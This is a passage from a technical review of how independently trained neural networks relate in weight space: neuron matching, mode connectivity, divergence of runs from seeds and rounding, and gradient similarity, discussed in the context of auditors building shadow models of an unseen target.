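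Reordering a list of weights does not change its Euclidean length, so the pairing with the highest total inner product also has the smallest distance. In the XOR example, the original neurons are (1, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −2), and the copy has them in the opposite order. Pairing the neurons in the listed order gives inner products of 0 and 0, while pairing them crosswise gives 3 and 7. The crosswise pairing has the higher total, and using it returns the cosine from 0 to 1 and removes the barrier.

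Step 3 is known as the assignment problem, because it also describes how to assign workers to jobs. A layer of N neurons has N! possible pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps that grows only as N³. Matching is harder in deep networks because the outgoing weights of one layer are the incoming weights of the next. The best order in each layer therefore depends on the order in the layers next to it, and nobody knows an efficient way to find the best order for all layers at once. Ainsworth and colleagues, who made weight matching popular, hold all layers but one fixed, solve the assignment problem for that layer, move to another, and repeat until nothing improves. The result is usually good but may not be the best possible.

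Activation matching pairs neurons that respond alike to the same inputs, as in the one-to-one matching that Li and colleagues used. It needs data, but Sharma, Kwok and colleagues found it reliable in more situations than weight matching (*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, 2024). Weight matching depends on a network's largest weights. Deleting the smallest weights before matching did not change the result, while deleting weights at random made it worse.

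### The conjecture that all solutions share one region

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that the barriers between separate runs come from the order of the neurons. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) give an informal version in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, which says that if two networks are wide enough, reordering the neurons of one can very probably make the barrier between them very small. All the solutions that training finds would then lie in a single low-loss region, apart from differences in neuron order.

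Entezari and colleagues proved a version of this for two-layer networks that still have their random initial weights. They also made many copies of one trained network, each with its neurons randomly reordered, and measured the barriers between the copies. These barriers were distributed much like those between separately trained networks. The conjecture predicts this result, but the result does not confirm it, because solutions that differ by more than the order of their neurons could have equally high barriers between them.

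Sharma and colleagues distinguish a weak reading of the conjecture, in which every pair of networks has a reordering that connects the two, from a strong reading, in which each network has a single reordering that connects it to all the others at once. The solutions form one region only if the strong reading is true. Nearly all experiments have compared pairs, so they test the weak reading.

Benzing and colleagues found that, in small fully connected networks, a reordering of the neurons computed after training also connected the networks at initialization. Sharma and colleagues extended this to whole trajectories and to a larger network, VGG-16, on CIFAR-10. They trained two copies from different initializations, matched them at the end, and applied that one reordering to checkpoints from every stage of training. Matching reduced the barrier between the finished networks from about 70 percentage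 points of error to between 3 and 8, and the barrier was also in that range at every earlier stage. Sharma and colleagues call such networks "essentially" connected, though 3 to 8 points is a considerable loss of accuracy.

The single reordering suggests that neurons that end up in corresponding roles already had those roles early in training. Weight matching could not have found this from the early checkpoints. It failed to align networks before about epoch 80 (an epoch is one pass through the data), probably because the large weights it depends on develop late. A reordering computed at initialization also did not lower the barrier after training in these larger networks, although Benzing and colleagues had found that it did in small ones.

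A pruning experiment gives evidence that doesn't depend on barriers. Sharma and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest fifth of one network's weights and retrained it, leaving a sparse pattern of connections. They then reordered the other network's neurons, applied the pattern to it, and retrained it from its own earlier weights. It reached full accuracy with as few as 7 percent of its weights. Without the reordering, the pattern failed at every level of sparsity. The two runs therefore had much in common in which connections mattered.

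To test the strong reading, Sharma and colleagues trained three networks, matched two of them to the third, and measured the barrier between those two. This barrier fell as the networks grew wider but stayed much higher than when the two were matched directly. Several shadow models matched to one reference may therefore not match each other.

### Narrow and deep networks

Width matters in the pairwise tests too. Ito and colleagues report that Ainsworth and colleagues had to make VGG-16 four times wider than usual, and ResNet-20 32 times wider, before matching brought the barrier on CIFAR-10 close to zero. Most weights connect one layer to the next, so a network that is 32 times wider has about a thousand times as many weights. *Mode connectivity* means that low-loss paths exist between networks. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025), which extends matching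 to networks made of many specialized subnetworks, also summarizes earlier results as showing that connectivity after matching improves with width and worsens with depth.

The usual explanation is that a wide network has more possible reorderings of its neurons, so a good one is more likely to exist. Ito and colleagues tested this by widening networks and averaging their weights without matching the neurons. They rescaled the averaged networks' outputs, which changes the networks' confidence but not their answers. The table shows how much less accurate the averaged network was than the originals.

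| Network and data | Width | Loss of accuracy without matching (points) | With weight matching (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 16× | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 16× | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Unmatched networks averaged well, and in three of the four cases they did better than matched ones, though the figures varied a lot between pairs. Randomly reordering the neurons did no harm either. Similar weights therefore cannot explain why these networks average well.

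The explanation is that both networks keep working side by side inside the average. Let a and b be their activations in some layer, and W and V the weight matrices that follow. If the averaged network's activations are (a + b)/2, its next layer computes

½(W + V) × ½(a + b) = ¼(Wa + Vb + Wb + Va)

The first two terms are what the original networks would have computed. The other two apply one network's weights to the other's activations. Trained weight matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, and in a very wide layer the other network's activations have only small components in those directions, so Wb and Va are nearly zero. The remaining terms equal half the average of the two original results. The nonlinear function also has to be almost additive, which Ito and colleagues confirmed by experiment. The activations shrink with every layer but keep their relative sizes, so the averaged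 network classifies like an ensemble of the two originals. When Ito and colleagues weakened the penalty on large weights during training, the matrices responded to more directions and the effect disappeared.

A follow-up by Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, uses this deliberately by choosing the order of neurons that makes the two cross terms as small as possible, instead of the order that makes the weights alike. The networks then connect at smaller widths. By adding their weights, the method could even combine a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on clothing. It could also combine two classifiers that had each learned a different half of CIFAR-10's classes. Networks trained for different tasks have not found the same solution, so a low barrier is weak evidence of similar weights unless the cosine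 after matching is also high.

### Transformers

Reordering neurons is not enough for transformers, because they have other symmetries. Each layer of a transformer reads from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its result to it. Anyone can rotate this vector without changing the model's answers, provided they also adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, included such rotations in their matching. They trained small Vision Transformers, which classify images, and a small six-layer version of the language model GPT-2, each from separate seeds. These are the loss barriers they found:

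| Method | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, books |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned matching starts from the result of weight matching and adjusts it by gradient descent to lower the loss of networks near the middle of the path. It uses training data and can tune about 33,000 independent numbers in the rotation alone, so it searches for a good path rather than taking a neutral measurement. But all the adjustments leave the model's function unchanged, so the zero barriers are real. In the language model, a barrier of 0.41 still multiplies the perplexity by about 1.5, compared with about 77 without matching.

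Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) studied larger models and harder data in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*. They gave some or all blocks of a transformer new random weights, retrained those blocks from three seeds, and matched the results. When they retrained only the first attention layer this way, straight low-loss paths appeared reliably on both images and text. Reordering the attention heads was not enough even in this case, but also aligning the matrices inside each head cut the barrier to 7–12% of its unmatched size.

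When all the blocks were new, such paths appeared only on small datasets. Tran and colleagues tried many head orders and seeds but found none on ImageNet or on three large text collections (WikiText-103, Enwik8 and One Billion Word). This case is the closest to two separately trained language models, and the result counts against the conjecture but doesn't refute it, because the search may have missed the right match. Tran and colleagues note that nobody has a complete list of the symmetries of a deep transformer, or a way to prove that a match is the best one. Their method matches heads and hidden neurons, whereas in experiments by Theus and colleagues, most of the final improvement came from adjusting the rotation of the residual stream.

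Tran and colleagues also proved that many current language models have less symmetry than the original transformer. Rotary position encoding, a common way to represent the order of words, places a rotation between the two matrices that set a head's attention scores. The rotation depends on the distance between two words, so an invertible matrix and its inverse cancel only if they commute with all these rotations. For a head with 64 dimensions, the invertible matrix then has 64 free numbers instead of 4,096.

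### Curved paths, and a script that produced related networks

Low-loss paths between trained networks can also be curved. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues connected trained networks with a curve, and Draxler and colleagues did so by gradually bending a straight line until the loss was low all along it. A curved path is a much weaker kind of connection than a straight one, because any number of points along it can be trained to have low loss, while a straight path is fixed by its two ends.

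*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that symmetry can rule out even curved paths between solutions of linear networks with invertible weight matrices. Any two perfect solutions of such a two-layer network differ by an invertible matrix. If its determinant is negative, no continuous path of perfect solutions joins them, because the determinant would have to pass through zero, making the matrix non-invertible. Swapping two neurons reverses the sign of the determinant, so a path always exists after a suitable reordering.

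Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, found that some of the best-known evidence for curved paths was less general than it had seemed. The training script that Garipov and colleagues published, and that others have used since, sets the seed to 1 unless the user chooses another. If someone runs the script twice to get two networks and doesn't change the seed, both start from the same initial weights. The trained networks still differ because the script doesn't seed some of the random changes it makes to the images.

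Tian and colleagues trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 twice using the script's default seed, and once more with seed 94. The cosine between the two default runs was between 0.45 and 0.98 in every layer, so they were clearly related. Between a default run and the third network, it was between −0.01 and 0.07. When they applied the original curve method to this unrelated pair, the training loss on the path rose above 1.15, compared with about 0.01 for a well-trained network and 2.3 for an untrained one. The 2018 work also included a pair of ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet, both fine-tuned from the same trained model. The check shows what the script does by default, but not which seeds anyone used in 2018. Tian and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the published results come from such related networks.

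The raw cosine can therefore show that two networks are related when accuracy scores would not, even though it is a poor measure of how similar two unrelated runs are. It works for related networks because those that start from the same weights often keep much of their original neuron numbering.

Curved low-loss paths do seem to exist between independently trained networks. Tian and colleagues move one network a small step toward the other, rescale its weights to their original spread, train it briefly to bring the loss back down, and repeat. They move the early layers first and add the later ones in stages. They connected separately trained networks of many architectures this way, including ResNet-18, for which the training loss on CIFAR-10 stayed below 0.04. But the test loss rose along that path, so the networks in the middle fit the training data but did worse on new images. Finding the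 path also took 21 hours on a high-end processor, with training at every step. Such a path shows that the low-loss region is connected, but it is almost no evidence about whether the networks at its ends have similar weights.

### The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make a bolder claim that doesn't depend on matching neurons. They propose that networks of the same architecture, whatever their data and initialization, have weights that lie close to one small shared subspace in each layer. To find it, they cut a layer's weights into short vectors, such as rows of a matrix, and stack the vectors from all the models. They then subtract the average and look for the few directions that account for most of the remaining variation. Their study covers more than 1,200 models, but these differ greatly in how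 independent they are.

| Collection | Origin |
|---|---|
| About 500 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B | All trained on the same base |
| 50 LLaMA3-8B and 8 Flan-T5 language models | Fine-tuned from one base per family |
| About 500 Vision Transformers | Downloaded from a public site without filtering |
| 20 StyleGAN2 image generators | Some trained from scratch, a few fine-tuned |
| 9 ResNet-50 classifiers | Trained from scratch on different datasets |
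| 20 generators of 3D shapes | Trained from scratch, one shape each |

The most impressive results come from models with a shared base. An adapter is a pair of small matrices whose product is added to the frozen weights of the base. When Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt adapters for unseen tasks from directions found in 450 others, the rebuilt adapters scored 72.3 on average, compared with 73.7 for the originals. But all of these adapters modify the same network, with the same numbering of neurons, so their shared structure is not evidence about separately trained networks. Developers who upload Vision Transformers also often start from one of a few public models, so that collection could count as independent only after someone checked each model's origin.

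The ResNet-50 classifiers are independent, but the method limits the dimension of the subspace it can find. A convolution layer contains many small filters, called kernels, one for each pairing of an input channel with an output channel. Kaushik and colleagues fit the shared directions to single kernels. A 3 × 3 kernel has nine numbers, so the "universal" subspace for such kernels has at most nine dimensions, whatever the weights are. Most convolution layers in a standard ResNet-50 have 1 × 1 kernels, which are single numbers, so any weights would fit into a one-dimensional subspace.

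When each network was rebuilt from directions found in the other eight, keeping 80 percent of the variation, the rebuilt networks averaged 77.9 percent accuracy, compared with 81.0 percent for the originals. This shows that separately trained networks use similar small filter shapes. But each rebuilt network still needs about 2.1 million coefficients of its own to specify how strongly each kernel uses each shape. Those coefficients encode which neuron connects to which, and nothing in the experiment suggests that separate runs share them.

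The 3D generators are a better test because their layers are ordinary matrices. The rebuilt versions stayed fairly close to the originals, but their average distance from the true shape rose from 0.051 to 0.087. Kaushik and colleagues kept enough directions to cover 95 percent of the variation, and they included the model being rebuilt when finding those directions. Both choices make a good reconstruction easier.

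The revised text of 2026 states that its main theorem does not prove universality. The theorem assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one distribution, that each trained model is close to the ideal solution for its task, and that the leading directions stand out clearly from the rest. Under these assumptions, the estimated subspace approaches the true one as the number of tasks grows. Only the experiments address whether the true subspace is small. The theorem is also about functions, and its result carries over to weights only for models that stay close to a shared base.

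A second theorem does cover separately trained networks, but it assumes most of what needs to be proved. It assumes that training selects, in each layer, exactly the directions in which that layer's inputs vary most. Kaushik and colleagues call it an open problem whether ordinary networks do this. It also assumes that if two networks use similar subspaces in one layer, the inputs to their next layers vary in similar ways. A copy of a network with its neurons reordered breaks this assumption. Its first layer receives the same pixels, but its second layer receives the same activations in a different order, so they vary along different directions. The theorem can therefore apply to separate runs only after someone has matched their neurons.

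Even if two models really share a subspace, their weights can differ. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, lie in the same plane but at a right angle to each other. Measures of overlap between subspaces can also be far from zero by chance. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compared pairs of unrelated random matrices by the cosine between their Gram matrices, which describe the directions a matrix responds to and how strongly. The average was 0.1427, because Gram matrices have no negative eigenvalues and so their overlaps cannot cancel out. An outsider might get the shared directions from public models, but the coefficients that distinguish a hidden model from others come from its own weights, which the outsider cannot see.

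## Finding when training runs part, and what causes it

Runs with different seeds end with very different weights and partly different features and answers. Researchers can't tell from the finished networks alone when the runs diverged, or whether the initialization, the data order or something else caused the divergence. They study this with a branching experiment. They train one network partway, copy it, change one thing in one of the copies, train both to the end, and measure how far apart they end up.

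### The branching experiment

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced the method:

1. Train a network for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, each with its own data order and its own random changes to the images.
4. Measure the barrier between the two finished networks, in percentage points of error.

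The network counts as stable at step k if the barrier is below 2 points. Random choices after step k then no longer affect which low-loss region the network ends up in. Repeating the experiment for many values of k shows when that region becomes fixed.

With k = 0, the two copies share their initialization and nothing else. Only the smallest network, LeNet, was stable from the start. For all the others, the network halfway between the two finished copies did no better than guessing. But every network became stable fairly early in training:

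| Network and data | Stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

These figures are for test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point Frankle and colleagues tried.

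A late split also leaves the copies less time to move apart, which alone could explain the result. Frankle and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by restarting the learning-rate schedule at the split and training the copies for the full number of steps, whatever the value of k. The barriers were the same as before, so they depend on the state of the network at step k rather than on how much training remains.

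Stability also mattered for pruning. Frankle and colleagues removed most of the weights from networks, reset the rest to their values at step k, and retrained the networks. These pruned networks reached full accuracy only if they were stable at step k.

### One changed weight

In these experiments the two copies received different batches at every step after the split, so the results don't show how small a difference is enough to separate them. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) altered one copy's weights a single time and removed all other randomness by making the hardware compute deterministically and giving both copies the same batches and image changes. When they altered nothing, the two copies stayed identical to the end.

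They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. At the start of training, a change of 0.01 percent of the initialization's size produced a large barrier between the finished networks. When they applied a change of this scale to fewer and fewer weights, changing about one in a million was still enough. This change is smaller than the rounding differences graphics processors introduce. Summers and Dinneen had already found that such a change makes accuracy vary between runs, and the barriers show that it also sends the networks to different low-loss regions.

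The sensitivity fell very quickly. When Kwok and colleagues made the same changes 0.5 percent of the way through training, after about 125 steps, the barriers were much smaller. Training was still in its warm-up then, the initial period in which the learning rate climbs from a low value. Halfway through training, only changes of about a tenth of the initialization's size still produced a barrier.

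At the start of training, the direction of the change hardly mattered. A change along the gradient of a random batch and a change in a random direction both led to high barriers. Direction mattered later, so a network that tolerates different data orders may not tolerate other changes of the same size.

Kwok and colleagues also tested whether the copies had found the same solution with their neurons in a different order. Matching the neurons by weight did not lower the barriers at all, whereas it usually lowers them at least somewhat for networks with different initializations. The researchers conclude that the copies probably compute different functions, though they can't rule out that a better matching method would connect the copies.

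Two other results support this conclusion. The higher the barrier between two copies, the more their features differed, as measured by CKA on the last block of layers. Combining the outputs of two copies also gave better accuracy when their features were less alike, which suggests that they had learned somewhat different things. The second result did not hold for Vision Transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Some copies with no barrier between them also had slightly different features.

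The training recipe affects how sensitive a network is. A longer warm-up and a wider network with fewer layers each made training more stable. Combining them helped more than either did alone, but a change at the start of training still separated the copies. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, made training less stable. The effects of batch size and weight decay (a steady shrinking of all weights) are unclear because Kwok and colleagues give opposite results in their main text and their appendix.

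### How a small difference grows

For plain gradient descent, a short calculation shows when a small difference grows. One step takes the weights θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate and ∇L the gradient of the loss. Suppose that a second copy starts a small distance δ away, along a direction in which the loss has curvature h, meaning that its slope rises by h per unit of distance. After one step the difference is about (1 − ηh)δ. There are three cases:

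- If h is between 0 and 2/η, both copies roll toward the bottom of the same valley, and the difference shrinks.
- If h is negative, the copies are on a ridge and roll away from each other.
- If h is greater than 2/η, each copy overshoots the bottom of the valley and lands higher on the other side. The difference changes sign and grows.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of −1, for example, the difference between the copies grows by 10 percent per step. If that rate stayed the same, the difference would grow exponentially and be almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

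Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training. The curves for small and large initial changes were also nearly the same, whereas under the simple calculation a change ten times as large would leave the copies ten times as far apart. The calculation only holds while the difference is tiny, so growth may still have been exponential for a short time at the start. Kwok and colleagues did not establish the mechanism.

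Other researchers have looked for the cause in large learning rates, which often make training overshoot. In *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025), a small ReLU network was trained to separate two classes of CIFAR-10. With moderate learning rates, the largest final curvature was close to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and the outcome changed smoothly with η. With larger ones, the final curvature could be almost anything below 2/η, and tiny changes in the learning rate or the initialization led to quite different results.

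This matters because people have a reason to use such learning rates. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that networks reached 90 percent accuracy fastest at about the learning rates where nearly all starting points were sensitive to small changes.

*Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) takes the idea furthest, in a minimal network trained on eight data points. If two neurons in the same layer have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical, so training can never leave the region where they match. Training moved chaotically within such a region, and there was another place outside it where training could end up. Under these conditions, the starting points that lead to different outcomes can be so completely intermixed that even two arbitrarily close ones may end differently,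 and no finite precision is enough to predict the result. This proves that training can behave this way, but not that it does in networks of ordinary size.

### Starting from a trained network

Fine-tuning starts from trained weights, which are usually much less sensitive to small changes than random ones. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 after training it on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. When they changed the weights by up to 1 percent of the initialization's size, the barrier between the fine-tuned copies was 0.00.

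The copies' weights still moved apart, by nearly the same distance whatever the size of the change. A change of 0.001 percent at the start of fine-tuning left them 39.4 apart at the end, and a change a thousand times as large left them 40.4 apart. Fine-tuned copies can therefore have clearly different weights and still lie in the same low-loss region.

Long training on the first task protects the fine-tuned copies from separating. When Kwok and colleagues started fine-tuning from a checkpoint taken 0.24 percent of the way through the first training, the copies separated much as they do when trained from scratch. Fine-tuning was also more stable going from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 than the reverse.

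More pretraining did not always lower the barriers for language models. Kwok and colleagues took checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of small language models, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps, and fine-tuned them on five language tasks. On two of these, which involve judging whether one text answers or follows from another, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. Kwok and colleagues saw the same tendency when they fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights, on school mathematics problems. A Vision Transformer given an additional round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as large as the version without it.

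Kwok and colleagues suspect that very long pretraining makes a model brittle. They averaged these results over only two runs each, and the Vision Transformers came from public releases whose exact training histories they did not know. Still, the exceptions show that two models fine-tuned from a shared base can end up in different regions.

### Rerunning a language model from its own seed

If changing one weight can separate two runs, rounding differences on graphics processors should too. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* tests this on models with a billion weights. DataDecide, a public collection of language models, includes several trained on the same 100 billion tokens with different seeds. The study repeated one of these runs twice, with the same code, data and seed but on different hardware. Both repeats started from exactly the same weights as the original.

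To see how the separation begins, the study also started three short runs from these weights, two of them on the same machine. After the first step, at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights differed between runs, although the distance between any two runs was only 0.0000025 times the length of the full weight vector. The loss, logged to four digits, first differed somewhere between step 7 and step 26. By step 100 the relative distance was about 0.02, an almost 8,000-fold increase that averages about 9 percent per step. Growth can't continue at that rate for long, because another 50 steps of it would put the runs as far apart as two unrelated models.

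Using a second machine of the same type made almost no difference, so the runs probably diverge because the order of additions varies within each processor. The program that computes the attention layers' gradients is one candidate, because it adds up its results in no fixed order, but the test did not isolate it.

Over the full run of 69,369 steps, the first repeat moved almost as far from the original as a model with a new seed would. At step 2,500, its distance from the original was 86 percent of the distance between two models with different seeds. This rose to 94 percent by step 35,000 and was 94 percent again at the end. The two repeats, which ran on the same kind of hardware, ended 93.5 percent as far from each other as two models with different seeds.

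The cosine between the weights of the original and the repeat was 0.110, compared with 0.0004 between models with different seeds. By distance the repeat looks like an almost unrelated model, but a cosine of 0.110 is several thousand times the chance level for a billion weights, so the shared seed leaves a clear trace even though most of the resemblance is gone. The two measures are consistent, because the relative distance between two vectors of equal length with cosine c is √(2 − 2c). This gives 1.41 for a cosine of zero and 1.33 for a cosine of 0.110, close to the measured 1.42 and 1.34.

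The models' behavior followed the same pattern. Across a large set of requests, two models' refusal rates for each request had a correlation of 0.984 if the models shared a base, 0.844 if their bases were trained separately from the same seed, and 0.811 if their bases had different seeds. The added similarity between models with a shared base therefore comes mostly from the trained weights, and very little from the seed.

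Two other models in the study each shared only the initialization or only the data order with an earlier run. Sharing either one made no detectable difference to behavior. The correlation was 0.822 for pairs that shared only the initialization or only the data order, and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. The comparison rests on four base models, and leaving one out could shift the averages by several hundredths, which is more than the whole advantage of rerunning the same seed. Initialization or data order could therefore still have an effect, but it must be small compared with that of a shared base.

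Rounding had much less effect on fine-tuning than on pretraining, where it alone moved runs almost as far apart as a new seed did. Two fine-tuning runs from the same base with the same fine-tuning seed ended 6.4 apart. With different fine-tuning seeds, which change only the order of the examples, the distance was 34.3. This is consistent with Kwok and colleagues' finding that trained networks are much less sensitive than random ones.

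So even if an auditor learned the seed of a large target model, a shadow model trained from that seed would stay close to the target's weights for only perhaps a hundred steps.

### Different weights, similar predictions

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, found that different networks followed remarkably similar paths during training, which seems to contradict all this. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, varying the architecture, size, training method and initialization, and saved each one about 70 times during training. They then traced the networks' paths by comparing the predictions of the 151,407 saved models.

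Their measure is the Bhattacharyya distance. For a single image it is

−log Σ √(p(c) q(c)),

where p(c) and q(c) are the probabilities that the two models give to class c, and the sum runs over all classes. The distance between two models is the average over all images. With two classes, it takes these values:

| First model's probabilities | Second model's probabilities | Distance |
|---|---|---|
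| 90%, 10% | 90%, 10% | 0 |
| 99%, 1% | 90%, 10% | 0.02 |
| 90%, 10% | 50%, 50% | 0.11 |
| 99%, 1% | 1%, 99% | 1.61 |

Comparing two runs step by step would be misleading, because one network may learn faster. Mao and colleagues therefore index each run by progress instead of training step. They mark two points, "ignorance", where a model gives every class the same probability, and "truth", where it gives the correct class a probability of 1. To measure a model's progress, they find the point closest to the model on the shortest path between the two, and take its position on that path, from 0 at ignorance to 1 at truth. The distance between two trajectories is the average Bhattacharyya distance between their models at equal progress. Two networks that follow the same path have a distance of zero, even if one moves twice as fast.

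Each model's predictions on the 50,000 training images form a point in a space with 450,000 dimensions. Mao and colleagues looked for a low-dimensional map that preserves the distances between these points. Three dimensions accounted for 76 percent of the structure of the distances, and 50 dimensions for 98 percent. Separation along one of the three dimensions makes two models closer instead of further apart. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, three dimensions accounted for 84 percent.

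Architecture had the most influence on the path, followed by the training method. Convolutional networks formed one group, and fully connected networks and Vision Transformers formed another. Learning rate and weight decay made little difference, and networks with the same configuration but different initializations followed nearly the same path. A large ResNet followed much the same path as a small one, but faster. Even networks first trained on random labels soon joined the usual path when trained on the correct ones.

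None of the networks took the shortest path from ignorance to truth. On that path, a model would become more certain of all images at the same rate, but real networks learn easy images first. Mao and colleagues suggest that this is why the networks took a longer path. Their explanation would fit the shared order of learning that Hacohen and colleagues found.

These similar paths are compatible with the separation that Kwok and colleagues measured. Kwok and colleagues measure distances and barriers between weights, while Mao and colleagues compare predictions, which can match even when the weights do not. Features can also differ along a shared path of predictions, because Morcos and colleagues found that features cluster by learning rate, which hardly affects these paths.

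The training images also leave little room for the paths to differ. All networks start by giving every class roughly equal probability, because their weights are random, and all successful ones end by giving the correct class nearly all the probability, because training rewards that. On test images, where nothing forces the networks to agree, three dimensions accounted for only 63 percent, and the architectures were easier to tell apart.

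A small average distance can also hide clear disagreements. Within each of the two groups of architectures, trajectories were about 0.1 apart on average. That figure could come from small differences in confidence on every image, or from perfect agreement on 15 of 16 images and complete, confident disagreement on the last. Two networks can therefore follow the same broad path and still differ on particular images, as the ResNets of D'Amour and colleagues did.

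For someone building shadow models, these results suggest that the target's architecture matters more than its seed, at least for predicting how its answers develop during training. They don't show that the same is true for predicting its answer on a particular record.

### How long a network remembers its initialization

Branching experiments show that the initialization can determine which solution a network reaches. Whether it also affects how good that solution is depends on the training recipe. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the scale of the initial weights instead of the seed, multiplying the usual random weights by factors from 0.1 to 2.5. They trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 from each scale and compared the resulting accuracies, averaged over ten seeds. A larger spread in accuracy between scales means that the initialization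 has a more lasting effect under that recipe.

| Recipe (batches of 128 images) | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, low learning rate | 26.5 |
| AdamW, same learning rate | 4.7 |
| Adam, same learning rate | 4.3 |
| Muon, same learning rate | 4.0 |
| Standard tuned recipe | 0.0 |

AdamW and Muon, like Adam, rescale the gradient before each step. The standard recipe uses plain gradient descent with momentum, a learning rate 100 times higher, weight decay and random image changes. It had the highest accuracy, 94.2 percent.

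With plain gradient descent at the low learning rate, every network classified at least 99.5 percent of the training images correctly. But their accuracy on test images ranged from 85.0 percent for the smallest initial weights to 58.6 percent for the largest. This spread was about the same after 5,000 epochs as after 300.

A network with only two weights shows why. Let it multiply its input by a and then by b, so that only the product ab affects the output, and let g be the slope of the loss with respect to that product. One step of gradient descent changes a to a − ηgb and b to b − ηga. If we square both and subtract, the middle terms cancel:

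new a² − new b² = (a² − b²)(1 − η²g²)

The quantity a² − b² measures how much the two weights differ in size, and the data don't determine it. Its starting value comes from the initialization, and each step reduces it only by a fraction η²g². With a learning rate of 0.001, η² is one millionth, so the network can fit its data long before the effect of the initialization fades. Weight decay at a rate λ shrinks both weights and reduces a² − b² by a fraction of about 2ηλ per step. This is usually much faster, because the fraction is proportional to η rather than η².

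Das and colleagues therefore measure forgetting by sums over all training steps instead of by epochs:

- for plain gradient descent, the sum of η² divided by the batch size
- for weight decay, λ times the sum of η
- for Adam and similar methods, the sum of η

The batch size matters because smaller batches give noisier gradients, which makes g² larger on average. With plain gradient descent at the low learning rate, the first sum was only 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000, which explains why longer training had so little effect. At a learning rate of 0.01, a weight decay that brought the second sum to 0.94 still left a spread of 17.4 points. Five times as much weight decay raised the sum to 4.7 and cut the spread to less than 1 point. Das and colleagues derive these sums from very simple networks and treat them only as a guide to ordinary ones. All their experiments use ResNets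 on CIFAR-10.

The solution a network reaches can still depend on the seed even when the scale of the initialization has little effect. Adam removed most of the effect of scale in these experiments, but Kwok and colleagues found that Adam made runs more likely to separate after a tiny change. A training recipe can therefore produce equally accurate networks from every starting point and still lead two almost identical starting points to different solutions.

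## Checking whether the shadow model's gradients point the same way as the target's

An auditor who can't see a target's weights can't compute its gradients either. Auditors often compute a shadow model's gradients instead and assume the target's would be similar. "Similar" can mean several things here, and two networks that are alike in one sense can be unrelated in another.

### Three kinds of gradient similarity

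- **Parameter gradients** are the slopes of the loss with respect to the weights. Comparing them between networks only makes sense if each weight in one network has a counterpart in the other. Most attacks that reconstruct training data from weights depend on them, and so do membership tests that use a record's gradient. Anyone who expects two networks to take the same path through training also assumes that their parameter gradients match.
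- **The tangent kernel** holds the inner products, within one network, between the parameter gradients of its outputs on pairs of inputs. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. Researchers who estimate which training examples shaped an answer depend on it.
- **Input gradients** are the slopes of the loss with respect to the input, such as the pixels of an image. Attackers use them to find small changes to an image that alter a classifier's answer.

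Weight symmetries affect each of these differently:

| Change that leaves the network's function the same | Parameter gradients | Tangent kernel | Input gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the neurons | Change | Stays the same | Stay the same |
| Rescaling a ReLU neuron | Change | Changes | Stay the same |

Input gradients depend only on the function a network computes, so no weight symmetry can change them. Two networks can still agree on every test image and have different input gradients at those images, because their outputs may change at different rates as the image changes.

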